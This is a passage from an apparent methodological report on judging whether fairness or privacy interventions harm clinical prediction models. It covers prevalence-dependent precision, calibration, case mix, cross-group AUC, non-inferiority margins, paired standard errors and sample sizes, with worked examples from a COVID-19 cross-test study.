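The adversarial model's 267 is inside that range. A lower threshold on the baseline could have produced the same result, so the threshold explanation is possible but not proven. The adversarial model could also be somewhat better or slightly worse than the baseline at this level of recall.

Comparing models at equal recall is useful, but a fixed recall target is a poor way to choose a threshold for patients. Van Calster and colleagues object to rules such as "we must find at least 90% of cancers". Such a rule can require very different thresholds depending on prevalence and specificity, and it doesn't account for the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a case.

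### Precision and prevalence

With r for recall, s for specificity and p for prevalence, a share r·p of all patients are true positives and a share (1 − s)(1 − p) are false positives. Therefore:

precision = r·p / [r·p + (1 − s)(1 − p)]

Rearranging the formula gives the prevalence behind a published result:

p / (1 − p) = [precision / (1 − precision)] × [(1 − s) / r]

For the baseline in the f2m row, precision is 0.7401, specificity 0.8768 and recall 0.6876. The right-hand side is (0.7401 / 0.2599) × (0.1232 / 0.6876) = 0.510, so p = 0.510 / 1.510 = 0.338.

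The same calculation gives a prevalence between 0.334 and 0.338 for all twelve rows of the cross-test table. Rohanian and colleagues state that they reduced the number of negatives to reach a prevalence of 0.5. At that prevalence, the f2m baseline's precision would have been 0.848 instead of 0.740. A difference in prevalence between men and women can't explain the lower figures. If half of all patients had COVID-19, the prevalence could be a third in one sex only if it were above a half in the other. Rohanian and colleagues don't mention rebalancing the groups for the cross-tests.

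The discrepancy is larger at the other hospital trusts. These are the baseline's figures:

| Tested in | Stated prevalence | Published precision | Precision at the stated prevalence | Prevalence implied by published precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | 0.015 | 0.726 | 0.07 | 0.333 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.111 | 0.776 | 0.45 | 0.345 |
| Portsmouth | 0.052 | 0.744 | 0.24 | 0.340 |

Birmingham had 624 positive and 42,095 negative patients. With the published recall and specificity, the model would correctly flag about 460 patients and wrongly flag about 5,860. About one in 14 flagged patients would have COVID-19, while the published precision implies nearly three in four.

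Other figures in the Birmingham row also imply different prevalences. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, should be 0.859 at the stated prevalence of 1.48% and 0.820 at a prevalence of one third. The published accuracy is 0.860, which fits the stated prevalence. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, should be 0.995 at the stated prevalence, but the published value is 0.868, which fits a prevalence of one third.

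Recall, specificity and AUC don't depend directly on prevalence, so we can use them to compare the two models without the published precision figures. A hospital should not rely on those figures to estimate how many of its flagged patients would be infected.

Prevalence also affects whether a more lenient threshold is worthwhile. Van Calster and colleagues recommend measuring this with net benefit:

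net benefit = true positives / n − w × false positives / n

Here n is the number of patients, and w is the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of finding a case. For the ovarian cancer model, a threshold of 10% corresponds to w = 1/9. The model found 414 cancers and raised 164 false alarms among 894 women, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (1/9) × 164/894 = 0.44.

In the f2m counts, the adversarial model finds 25 more cases than the baseline and raises 21 more false alarms. Its net benefit is higher for anyone who thinks a false alarm is no worse than a missed case. If recall and specificity changed by the same amounts at Birmingham's prevalence, the model would raise more than 27 extra false alarms for each additional case it found. A hospital might reasonably reject that trade-off, even though both models rank patients equally well in each setting.

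### What a level AUC can hide

AUC averages over all thresholds, but a hospital uses one. Suppose an intervention changes the scores of the 3,000 invented patients from the start of the report like this:

| Score | Sick patients, baseline | Sick patients, with intervention | Healthy patients, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 500 | 612 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 173 | 240 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
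| 0.1 | 100 | 115 | 1,400 |

The AUC is 0.878 for both models. The intervention raised the scores of 112 sick patients from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowered the scores of 15 others from 0.6 to 0.1, and the effects on AUC cancel exactly. At a threshold of 0.5, the hospital was already flagging the 112, so their higher scores don't change who is flagged, but it now misses the other 15. Recall falls from 0.80 to 0.785 while specificity stays at 0.85, so comparing recall at equal specificity reveals a loss that doesn't show up in the AUC.

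AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the disease. In the study by Van Calster and colleagues, the ovarian cancer model had an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

They corrected this by rescaling the model's predictions to match the observed cancers more closely. Rescaling kept the patients in the same order, so AUC didn't change. But at the same 10% threshold, recall rose while specificity and precision fell. The COVID-19 cross-tests show the same pattern, which here came entirely from rescaling the scores.

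A fairness or privacy method could rescale a model's risk scores as a side effect. Plotting predicted risk against the observed share of cases, separately for each model and test group, would show this. Rescaling matters most where doctors see the predicted risk itself, since a patient told their risk is 5% may choose differently from one told it is 20%.

### Easier and harder patients

A model's AUC also depends on which patients are in the test set, often called the case mix. Adding 2,000 obviously healthy people to the baseline in the table, all with a score of 0.1, raises AUC from 0.878 to 0.914 even though the model is the same. At a threshold of 0.5, specificity rises from 0.85 to 0.925, while recall and precision don't change.

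Case mix is one reason why Pfohl and colleagues warn against treating unequal performance as proof of a faulty model. Suppose each patient's measurements show a true risk of either 0.2 or 0.8, with the same meaning in both sexes, and a model reports that risk exactly. No model could do better with these measurements. Here are its results for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Women | Men |
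|---|---|---|
| Patients with a risk of 0.2 | 900 | 500 |
| Patients with a risk of 0.8 | 100 | 500 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Most sick women have a risk of 0.2, the same as many healthy women, so the model misses them. Equal recall would require either different thresholds for men and women with the same risk or less accurate predictions.

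Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the data to check whether a difference in risks explains a difference in recall. In the example, this would mean weighting the whole population so that 90% of it had a risk of 0.2, as among the women, and recalculating recall. The result would be 0.31, the same as for women, so the difference in risks explains the low recall. In census data, the model's inputs explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

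The reweighted comparison can't show that a model is good. If an intervention replaced every score with a worse one based on the same measurements, reweighting would still explain the difference between men and women. The choice of characteristics to reweight also matters. Matching the groups on their measurements is enough only if the same measurements indicate the same risk in both, and the same haemoglobin level doesn't indicate the same risk of anaemia in men and women.

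Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, used real X-rays to test the effect of case mix. They chose thresholds that gave a false positive rate of 20% across all patients in each of two collections, then measured the rate for each racial group. For the label "no finding" (no visible disease), the rate for Black patients was 3 percentage points above the target in one collection and 5 points above it in the other. A false positive for this label is a sick patient declared healthy, so the higher rate could lead to missed diagnoses.

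However, recall shifted in the same direction, and AUC was largely similar across groups. Black patients in these collections were also younger on average and more often had X-rays with no finding. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images to balance race, age and disease prevalence, false positive rates moved close to 20% in every group. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) makes a similar point about an earlier study of missed diagnoses, arguing that a single threshold should be expected to perform differently across groups that differ in age and disease prevalence.

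Case mix didn't explain all the differences between groups. After resampling, Black patients still had lower recall and fewer false positives for fluid around the lungs, and in one collection their AUC was lower too. This could be a problem with the model, but errors in the diagnoses recorded for the images, which resampling can't correct, could also contribute.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, compared the sexes without such balancing. They trained a network on each of three X-ray collections to recognise five conditions and "no finding", with the same thresholds for both sexes. Each cell gives the result for women, followed by the result for men:

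| Collection | AUC | F1 | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.798, 0.853 | 0.635, 0.791 | 0.783, 0.750 | 0.570, 0.800 |
| Maryland | 0.901, 0.933 | 0.702, 0.788 | 0.812, 0.894 | 0.680, 0.776 |
| Spain | 0.913, 0.958 | 0.751, 0.784 | 0.792, 0.746 | 0.680, 0.794 |

On the Stanford images, the sexes differ by 0.055 in AUC and by 0.156 in F1. Recall is higher for women but specificity is much lower, so the network ranks women's images less well and in effect applies a more lenient threshold to them. AUC reflects only the ranking problem. In the Spanish collection, the difference in F1 (0.033) is smaller than the difference in AUC (0.045), so the F1 difference isn't simply a larger version of the AUC difference.

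F1 is also hard to compare between groups because it includes precision, which depends on prevalence. With the Stanford recall and specificity for women, F1 for a single condition would be 0.56 if 30% of patients had it and 0.28 if 10% did. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, F1 was the only one to fail both of their criteria for a good measure. One of their objections is that it doesn't count healthy patients whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.

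Rafferty and Rajan link the lower performance on women to women's small share of the Stanford images (34%). But women made up 53% of the Spanish images, and the AUC difference there was nearly as large. Harder cases among women could also produce these results.

When the spread within groups differs, a model can look better for one group on one metric and worse for the same group on another. In *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models*, Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) predicted behavioural measures from the brain scans of young Americans. Of the 20 measures they could predict at least modestly, 15 had a higher correlation between predicted and true scores for Black participants than for white participants, but 18 also had a higher squared error for Black participants.

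In a simulation, two groups had exactly the same relationship between inputs and outcomes. A wider spread of inputs in one group increased its correlation, while a wider spread of outcomes increased its error. Neither result meant that the model had learnt the wrong relationship for that group.

Case mix is much less of a problem for the intervention effect, because both models are tested on the same people. It can still change the size of the effect, since an intervention that harms only the difficult cases appears more harmful in a group with many of them.

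### Ranking men against women

The AUC for each sex compares patients only with others of the same sex, but a hospital with one free bed may have to choose between a man and a woman. Suppose two healthy women have scores of 0.20 and 0.40, and two sick women have 0.50 and 0.70. The model gives men the same scores plus 0.25, so the healthy men have 0.45 and 0.65 and the sick men have 0.75 and 0.95. The AUC is 1 for each sex, even though the sick woman with 0.50 ranks below the healthy man with 0.65.

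Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, call the corresponding measure xAUC:

xAUC(a, b) = probability that a random positive from group a scores higher than a random negative from group b

In the example, xAUC is 1 for sick men against healthy women and 0.75 for sick women against healthy men. The overall AUC is a weighted average of the two within-group AUCs and the two xAUCs. With equal numbers in each of the four categories, it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.94.

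Kallus and Zhou found an example in data from the Framingham Heart Study. Their model for predicting heart disease within ten years had an AUC of 0.768 for both sexes. Men who developed the disease ranked above women who didn't 79.5% of the time, but women who developed it ranked above men who didn't only 73.7% of the time. If doctors gave preventive care to the highest-ranked patients first, women who needed it would be more likely to be passed over for men who didn't than the reverse.

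Comparisons across groups can also reverse the difference seen within groups. In a model of reoffending trained on American court data, Kallus and Zhou found an AUC of 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white ones, so the model seemed slightly better for Black defendants. But in pairs of a Black person who didn't reoffend and a white person who did, it correctly ranked the Black person as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked the pair correctly 81% of the time.

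The xAUCs can be unequal even when the scores are accurate. If heart disease is more common in men, accurate risk estimates will tend to be higher for healthy men than for healthy women. Kallus and Zhou were able to make the two xAUCs almost equal by rescaling one group's scores, with little effect on overall AUC, but they don't assume that this is right. Rescaling could make the predicted risks less accurate.

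A cross-test can't detect this problem because its test set contains only one group. An intervention could shift all men's scores upwards and leave every cross-test AUC unchanged. Finding such a shift requires testing a model trained for use on both sexes on a test set that includes both, then comparing its two xAUCs with those of its baseline.

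## When a small difference supports a finding of no damage

In the COVID-19 cross-tests, the adversarial model lost at most 0.0015 AUC, and Rohanian and colleagues concluded that the method had done no damage. A difference that small supports the conclusion only if the test was precise enough to detect a harmful loss. If chance alone can move the result by 0.03, the measured loss could easily be 0.0015 when the true loss is 0.02.

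### Failing to find a loss and ruling one out

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models perform equally well and checks whether the data contradict this. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that when a test detects no difference, the models may perform equally well, or the study may have too little data to reveal a difference.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the intervention causes a loss of at least δ. The researchers then have to rule this out:

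- assumption to reject: baseline AUC − AUC with intervention ≥ δ
- claim to support: baseline AUC − AUC with intervention < δ

Here δ is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that would still count as harmless. The researchers calculate a one-sided 95% limit, which is roughly the largest loss that the data leave plausible. If the limit is below δ, the intervention passes. The same number is the upper end of a two-sided 90% confidence interval. Here are four invented results with a margin of 0.01:

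| Observed loss of AUC | 90% interval | Loss detected? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | −0.020 to 0.024 | No | No |
| 0.002 | −0.003 to 0.007 | No | Yes |
| 0.004 | 0.001 to 0.007 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.015 | 0.011 to 0.019 | Yes | No |

The observed loss was the same in the first two studies, but only the second supports a finding of no damage. The third study was precise enough to detect a loss too small to matter.

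An equivalence test also requires any gain to be smaller than the margin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models that identify people who have had a heart attack from their survey answers, using a margin of 0.005 fixed in advance. The preferred model beat one alternative by 0.0042, with a 90% interval from 0.0031 to 0.0053. It was therefore non-inferior to the alternative, but the two weren't shown to be equivalent, because the true difference could exceed 0.005. Since a gain isn't damage, someone checking for damage needs to show only non-inferiority.

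The starting assumption matters most for small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who presumes that a model is fair, with a pessimist, who presumes that it is unfair. With few patients, either presumption is hard to overturn, so the conclusion largely depends on which one the analysis starts from. A non-inferiority test starts from the pessimistic one. That seems right when a hospital wants to add a privacy method and any missed diagnoses would harm its patients.

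### Setting the margin

The margin is the largest loss of diagnostic performance that people will accept in exchange for more privacy or fairness. Doctors and patients should have the main say in choosing it, with statisticians advising on how many patients the test would need. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) also bases the choice on both statistical reasoning and clinical judgment. The developers of the privacy or fairness method shouldn't decide alone, because a wide margin makes their method easier to approve.

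Researchers also need to set the margin before seeing the results, or they could pick one just above the limit they obtained. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy in advance and uses it for every later comparison.

Published AUC margins vary widely. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) uses 0.05, ten times the margin used by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, partly because a narrower margin needs a much larger sample. But the need for a larger sample doesn't show that a loss of nearly 0.05 is harmless.

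A recall margin translates directly into patients. With 1,000 sick patients, a margin of 0.02 allows up to 20 more missed cases. An AUC margin of 0.01 means that one more pair in every 100 sick–healthy pairs can be in the wrong order, which is harder to picture. Converting it into missed cases requires an assumption about the scores. Suppose the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal spread, the baseline AUC is 0.84, and specificity stays at 0.87:

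| Loss of AUC | Extra missed cases per 1,000 sick patients |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 105 |

Real scores may behave differently, and recall can fall even when AUC stays the same. A hospital that worries mainly about missed cases should also set a margin for recall and compare the models at equal specificity.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data would support, instead of starting from a chosen margin. Readers can then apply their own margin, though they still have to decide how large a loss to accept. This approach would be useful for studies that never set a margin, such as the COVID-19 study.

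### The precision of an AUC

A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary between random samples of patients. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used approximation for AUC in 1982. For an AUC of A, measured on n₁ positives and n₀ negatives:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the probability that two random positives both outscore the same negative. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the probability that one positive outscores two random negatives.

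Take an AUC of 0.84 with 1,000 positives and 2,000 negatives. A² is 0.7056, Q₁ is 0.7241 and Q₂ is 0.7670, so:

SE² = (0.134 + 18.5 + 122.7) / 2,000,000 = 0.0000707

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.0084. The 95% interval therefore extends about 0.016 on either side of the AUC, roughly ten times the loss observed in the COVID-19 study. Adding healthy patients to a test group with few sick ones barely narrows the interval. Doubling the negatives would lower the standard error only to 0.0081, while doubling the positives would lower it to 0.0063.

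### Comparing two models on the same patients

Those standard errors don't make a loss of 0.0015 meaningless, because both models face the same patients. If the sample happens to contain many easy cases, both AUCs rise, and most of that shared luck cancels in the difference. A paired comparison takes this into account:

SE of the difference = √(SE_B² + SE_I² − 2r × SE_B × SE_I)

B is the baseline, I is the model with the intervention, and r is the correlation between their AUC estimates across repeated samples of patients.

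We can apply this to a loss of 0.0015 under four assumptions:

- The test group has 1,000 positives and 2,000 negatives.
- Both AUCs have a standard error of 0.0084.
- The correlation r is 0.9, which is a guess, because the COVID-19 study doesn't report it.
- The comparison is between two finished networks, so it ignores variation between training runs.

The standard error of the difference is then 0.0084 × √0.2 = 0.0038. The one-sided 95% limit is 0.0015 + 1.645 × 0.0038 = 0.0077, or about 0.008. The intervention passes a margin of 0.01 and fails one of 0.005. Other correlations give other verdicts:

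| Correlation r | Limit on the loss | Margin of 0.01 | Margin of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (different patients) | 0.021 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.8 | 0.0102 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.9 | 0.0077 | Passes | Fails |
| 0.98 | 0.0043 | Passes | Passes |

Researchers with the individual scores don't have to guess r. For each sick patient, DeLong's method calculates the share of healthy patients who score lower under each model, then takes the difference between the two shares. For each healthy patient, it does the same with the share of sick patients who score higher. The spread of these differences gives the standard error.

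With the bootstrap, researchers instead draw patients at random with replacement, keeping both models' scores for each patient together, and recalculate the difference in AUC. They repeat this a few thousand times and use the 95th percentile of the losses as the limit. If some patients have several records, they should draw all of a patient's records together. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops a non-inferiority test for clustered data of this kind.

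The survey study shows how much pairing helps. Each of its test sets had about 88,000 people, around 5,000 of whom had had a heart attack. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, a single AUC would have a standard error of about 0.0035, which would be too large to test a margin of 0.005 if the models had been tested on different people. The paired interval quoted earlier implies a standard error of about 0.0007. The preferred model passed against all nine alternatives, but that result is for everyone combined. At one threshold, the model identified 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but 75.4% of the women.

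Recall also needs a paired comparison, which depends on the patients the models disagree about. Suppose that, of 1,000 sick patients, the baseline finds 30 that the model with the intervention misses, and misses 25 that the other model finds. Recall falls by 5 patients in 1,000, or 0.005, with a standard error of about √55 / 1,000 = 0.0074. The upper confidence limit on the loss is 0.017, which is within a margin of 0.02.

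### Variation between training runs

Retraining the same network with a different random seed (the number that fixes its random choices) changes its AUC. A larger test set doesn't reduce this variation, so a claim about a method, rather than one trained network, needs several training runs.

The medians that Rohanian and colleagues published don't show how far apart their three runs were. For example, AUCs of 0.843, 0.842 and 0.790 would have the same median as 0.843, 0.842 and 0.841, even though one run in the first set did much worse. In the f2m row, the baseline's recall and precision imply an F1 score of 0.713, but the published score is 0.710, so these figures can't all come from a single run. The mismatch could arise from taking the median of each measure separately or from averaging over several data splits.

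Suppose we average three runs of each model and add the variation between runs to the worked case. If AUC has a standard deviation of 0.003 between runs, the limit rises from 0.0077 to 0.0089, which is still below a margin of 0.01. If the standard deviation is 0.008, the limit rises to 0.014, which is above the margin. Both limits are optimistic because we calculated them as if the standard deviation were known, and three runs give only a crude estimate of it.

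The standard deviation of 0.008 comes from Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. They re-examined a comparison of two ways of training an image model, with two runs each and average AUCs less than 0.006 apart. Even if the methods were equal, a test with two runs each would have established equivalence within 0.01 only about 3% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take 12 runs per method, or 45 with a margin of 0.005. These counts are rough because the standard deviation was estimated from only four runs. Knopov and Shvai recommend estimating it from a pilot of four to six runs per method before planning the real test.

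Group results can vary more than overall results. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained networks 50 times in each of several settings. Overall F1 scores were fairly stable, but the gaps in error rates between men and women varied widely, mainly because of the order of the training examples. Predictions were least stable for under-represented groups.

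Ganesh and colleagues also found that fairness varied about as much between successive passes through the data in one run as between separate runs. Measuring fairness after each of many passes in a single run could therefore avoid most of the retraining. But their networks had reached stable accuracy, and it isn't clear that the COVID-19 network had after 15 passes.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with six random seeds. The resulting error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on recordings similar to the training data, but by 8.57 points on an unfamiliar collection. The model with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on the unfamiliar ones. A cross-test also uses people unlike those in the training data, so results that are stable across seeds in ordinary testing may not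 be stable in a cross-test.

In another test collection, the model made the most errors on Black speakers. The error rate for this group varied by 4.68 points between training seeds, while the usual bootstrap interval for one run was 1.76 points wide. The bootstrap resamples only the test data, so it doesn't measure how much the error rate would change if the model were retrained.

The results of some methods hardly vary between runs. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested one that adjusts a model's decisions after training, and nearly every group result was the same across 20 seeds. That method picks the group to help by counting its members, so chance has little effect. Adversarial training uses several networks with random starting weights, so a researcher can't assume its results will be as stable.

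### Six cross-tests on overlapping patients

Rohanian and colleagues ran six cross-tests, and the adversarial model had higher recall in all six. If the tests were independent and recall were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of six increases would be 1 in 64. But the tests are not independent, because they all draw on the same Oxford patients. A white woman of 70 is in the test set when the model trains on men, on non-white patients or on younger patients, and in the training set for the other three tests. Anything unusual about the sample, such as the use of negatives from before the pandemic, can affect all six results.

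If six results have equal variance and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their mean is as precise as the mean of 6 / (1 + 5ρ) independent results. If ρ were 0.5, for example, the mean of six cross-tests would be about as precise as the mean of 1.7 independent tests. Results from six separate hospitals would confirm the finding much better.

*Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms* (Straw and Wu, 2022), a study of liver disease, has a more extreme version of this problem. Straw and Wu split the same 583 patients into training and test sets 100 times, then used the 100 results to test whether differences between the sexes were significant. For one model, accuracy on women averaged 73.3% with a standard deviation of 3.95 points. Treating the splits as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 points, which would shrink with more splits even though they add no patients. The data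 contain only 142 women, which suggests a standard error of about 3.7 points.

Bootstrapping can partly account for the overlap. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) examined 158 subgroups of intensive-care patients, many of them overlapping. It used the same bootstrap samples of patients to calculate results for every subgroup, which preserved the correlations between those results. The same approach would work for the test sets of six cross-tests, but capturing the overlap between their training sets would also require retraining the networks.

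Researchers can claim that no group suffers a loss beyond the margin only if all six cross-tests pass. They don't have to correct for multiple testing, because extra tests make this claim harder to support. If each test had an independent 80% chance of passing, all six would pass only 26% of the time. Because every test must pass, reporting the worst direction with its confidence limit is more informative than counting how many directions passed.

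### An AUC of zero from one man

In *Human-Centered Multi-Sensor Framework for Identifying Driving Patterns Associated with Cognitive Decline*, Moshfeghi, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026) tried to detect mild cognitive impairment from how 51 older people drove. Nine women and one man had the condition. The model's AUC was 0.698 overall but 0.000 for men.

The AUC of zero for men depends on one man's score. He was the only one of the 28 men in the study with the condition, and the model scored him lower than the other 27. When the model used only the driving data, he ranked above 18 of them, which raised the AUC for men to 0.667, but the model still missed him at its threshold.

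The usual ways of estimating uncertainty would make the least certain result in the study look perfectly precise here. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of zero when the AUC is zero. A bootstrap sample of the men also has an AUC of zero if it includes the one case, and its AUC is undefined if it doesn't.

The testing procedure may also have contributed. Moshfeghi and colleagues scored each driver with a model trained on the other 50. This man was the only man with the condition, so he was in the training data for the other 27 men's models, but his own model was trained on no men with the condition. Since sex was an input, his model may have had a stronger tendency than theirs to give men low scores.

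The AUC for women was 0.429, based on nine cases. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.67, so the model could be anywhere from worse than guessing to moderately useful for women. The overall interval was also wide, from 0.493 to 0.872. An earlier version of the analysis reported an AUC of 0.972, which Moshfeghi and colleagues attribute to data leakage and to treating each of the 20,145 trips as a separate case.

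With only one case among the men, an intervention could move their AUC from 0.000 to 0.667, or the reverse, without showing anything about men in general. Their result is better reported as "one case, AUC not estimated".

### Enough patients in every group

A sample size calculated for the whole population can include very few people from some groups. In a kidney injury example, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* starts from a recommended minimum of 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients.

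*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives a minimum of 347 people, 149 of them with the outcome, for a 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide around one AUC. Halving the width takes about four times as many people. Each test group in a cross-test has to meet the sample size target on its own.

In medical imaging, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) found that a typical interval for AUC was still wider than 0.05 with 1,000 test cases. The median test set in classification studies had 500 images, according to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025). If a third of those were positive and r were 0.9, a study that observed no loss would still have a limit of 0.015, too high to pass a margin of 0.01 even before dividing the images by sex.

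Comparing one group with another takes even more data, because the two groups contain different people. *KAISEN* (2026) simulated the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 in recall between two groups and found it was 15% with 1,000 patients per group and 88% with 12,000. The median subgroup in its benchmark had 308 patients. The simulated percentages are rough, because the smallest detectable differences listed beside them imply a much higher chance of detection.

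André and colleagues write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to report confidence intervals for AI-enabled medical devices, but the agency's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes its recommendations as nonbinding. The draft refers to studies that quantify uncertainty and to subgroup analyses, according to the law firm Fenwick in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

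### What a cross-test report should contain

- The training and test group for each result, in words, with the number of positives and negatives in each.
- Within-group and cross-group results for both models, and the attributes that the intervention could still act on in each run.
- The non-inferiority margin, who set it and when, and how many extra missed cases it allows.
- The loss in each direction, with a one-sided 95% limit from a paired comparison.
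- Recall and specificity at the original threshold, and recall at equal specificity.
- The result of every training run, with its seed.
- How far the cross-tests share patients, and which direction did worst.
- Any group with too few positives for a meaningful estimate, marked as untested.
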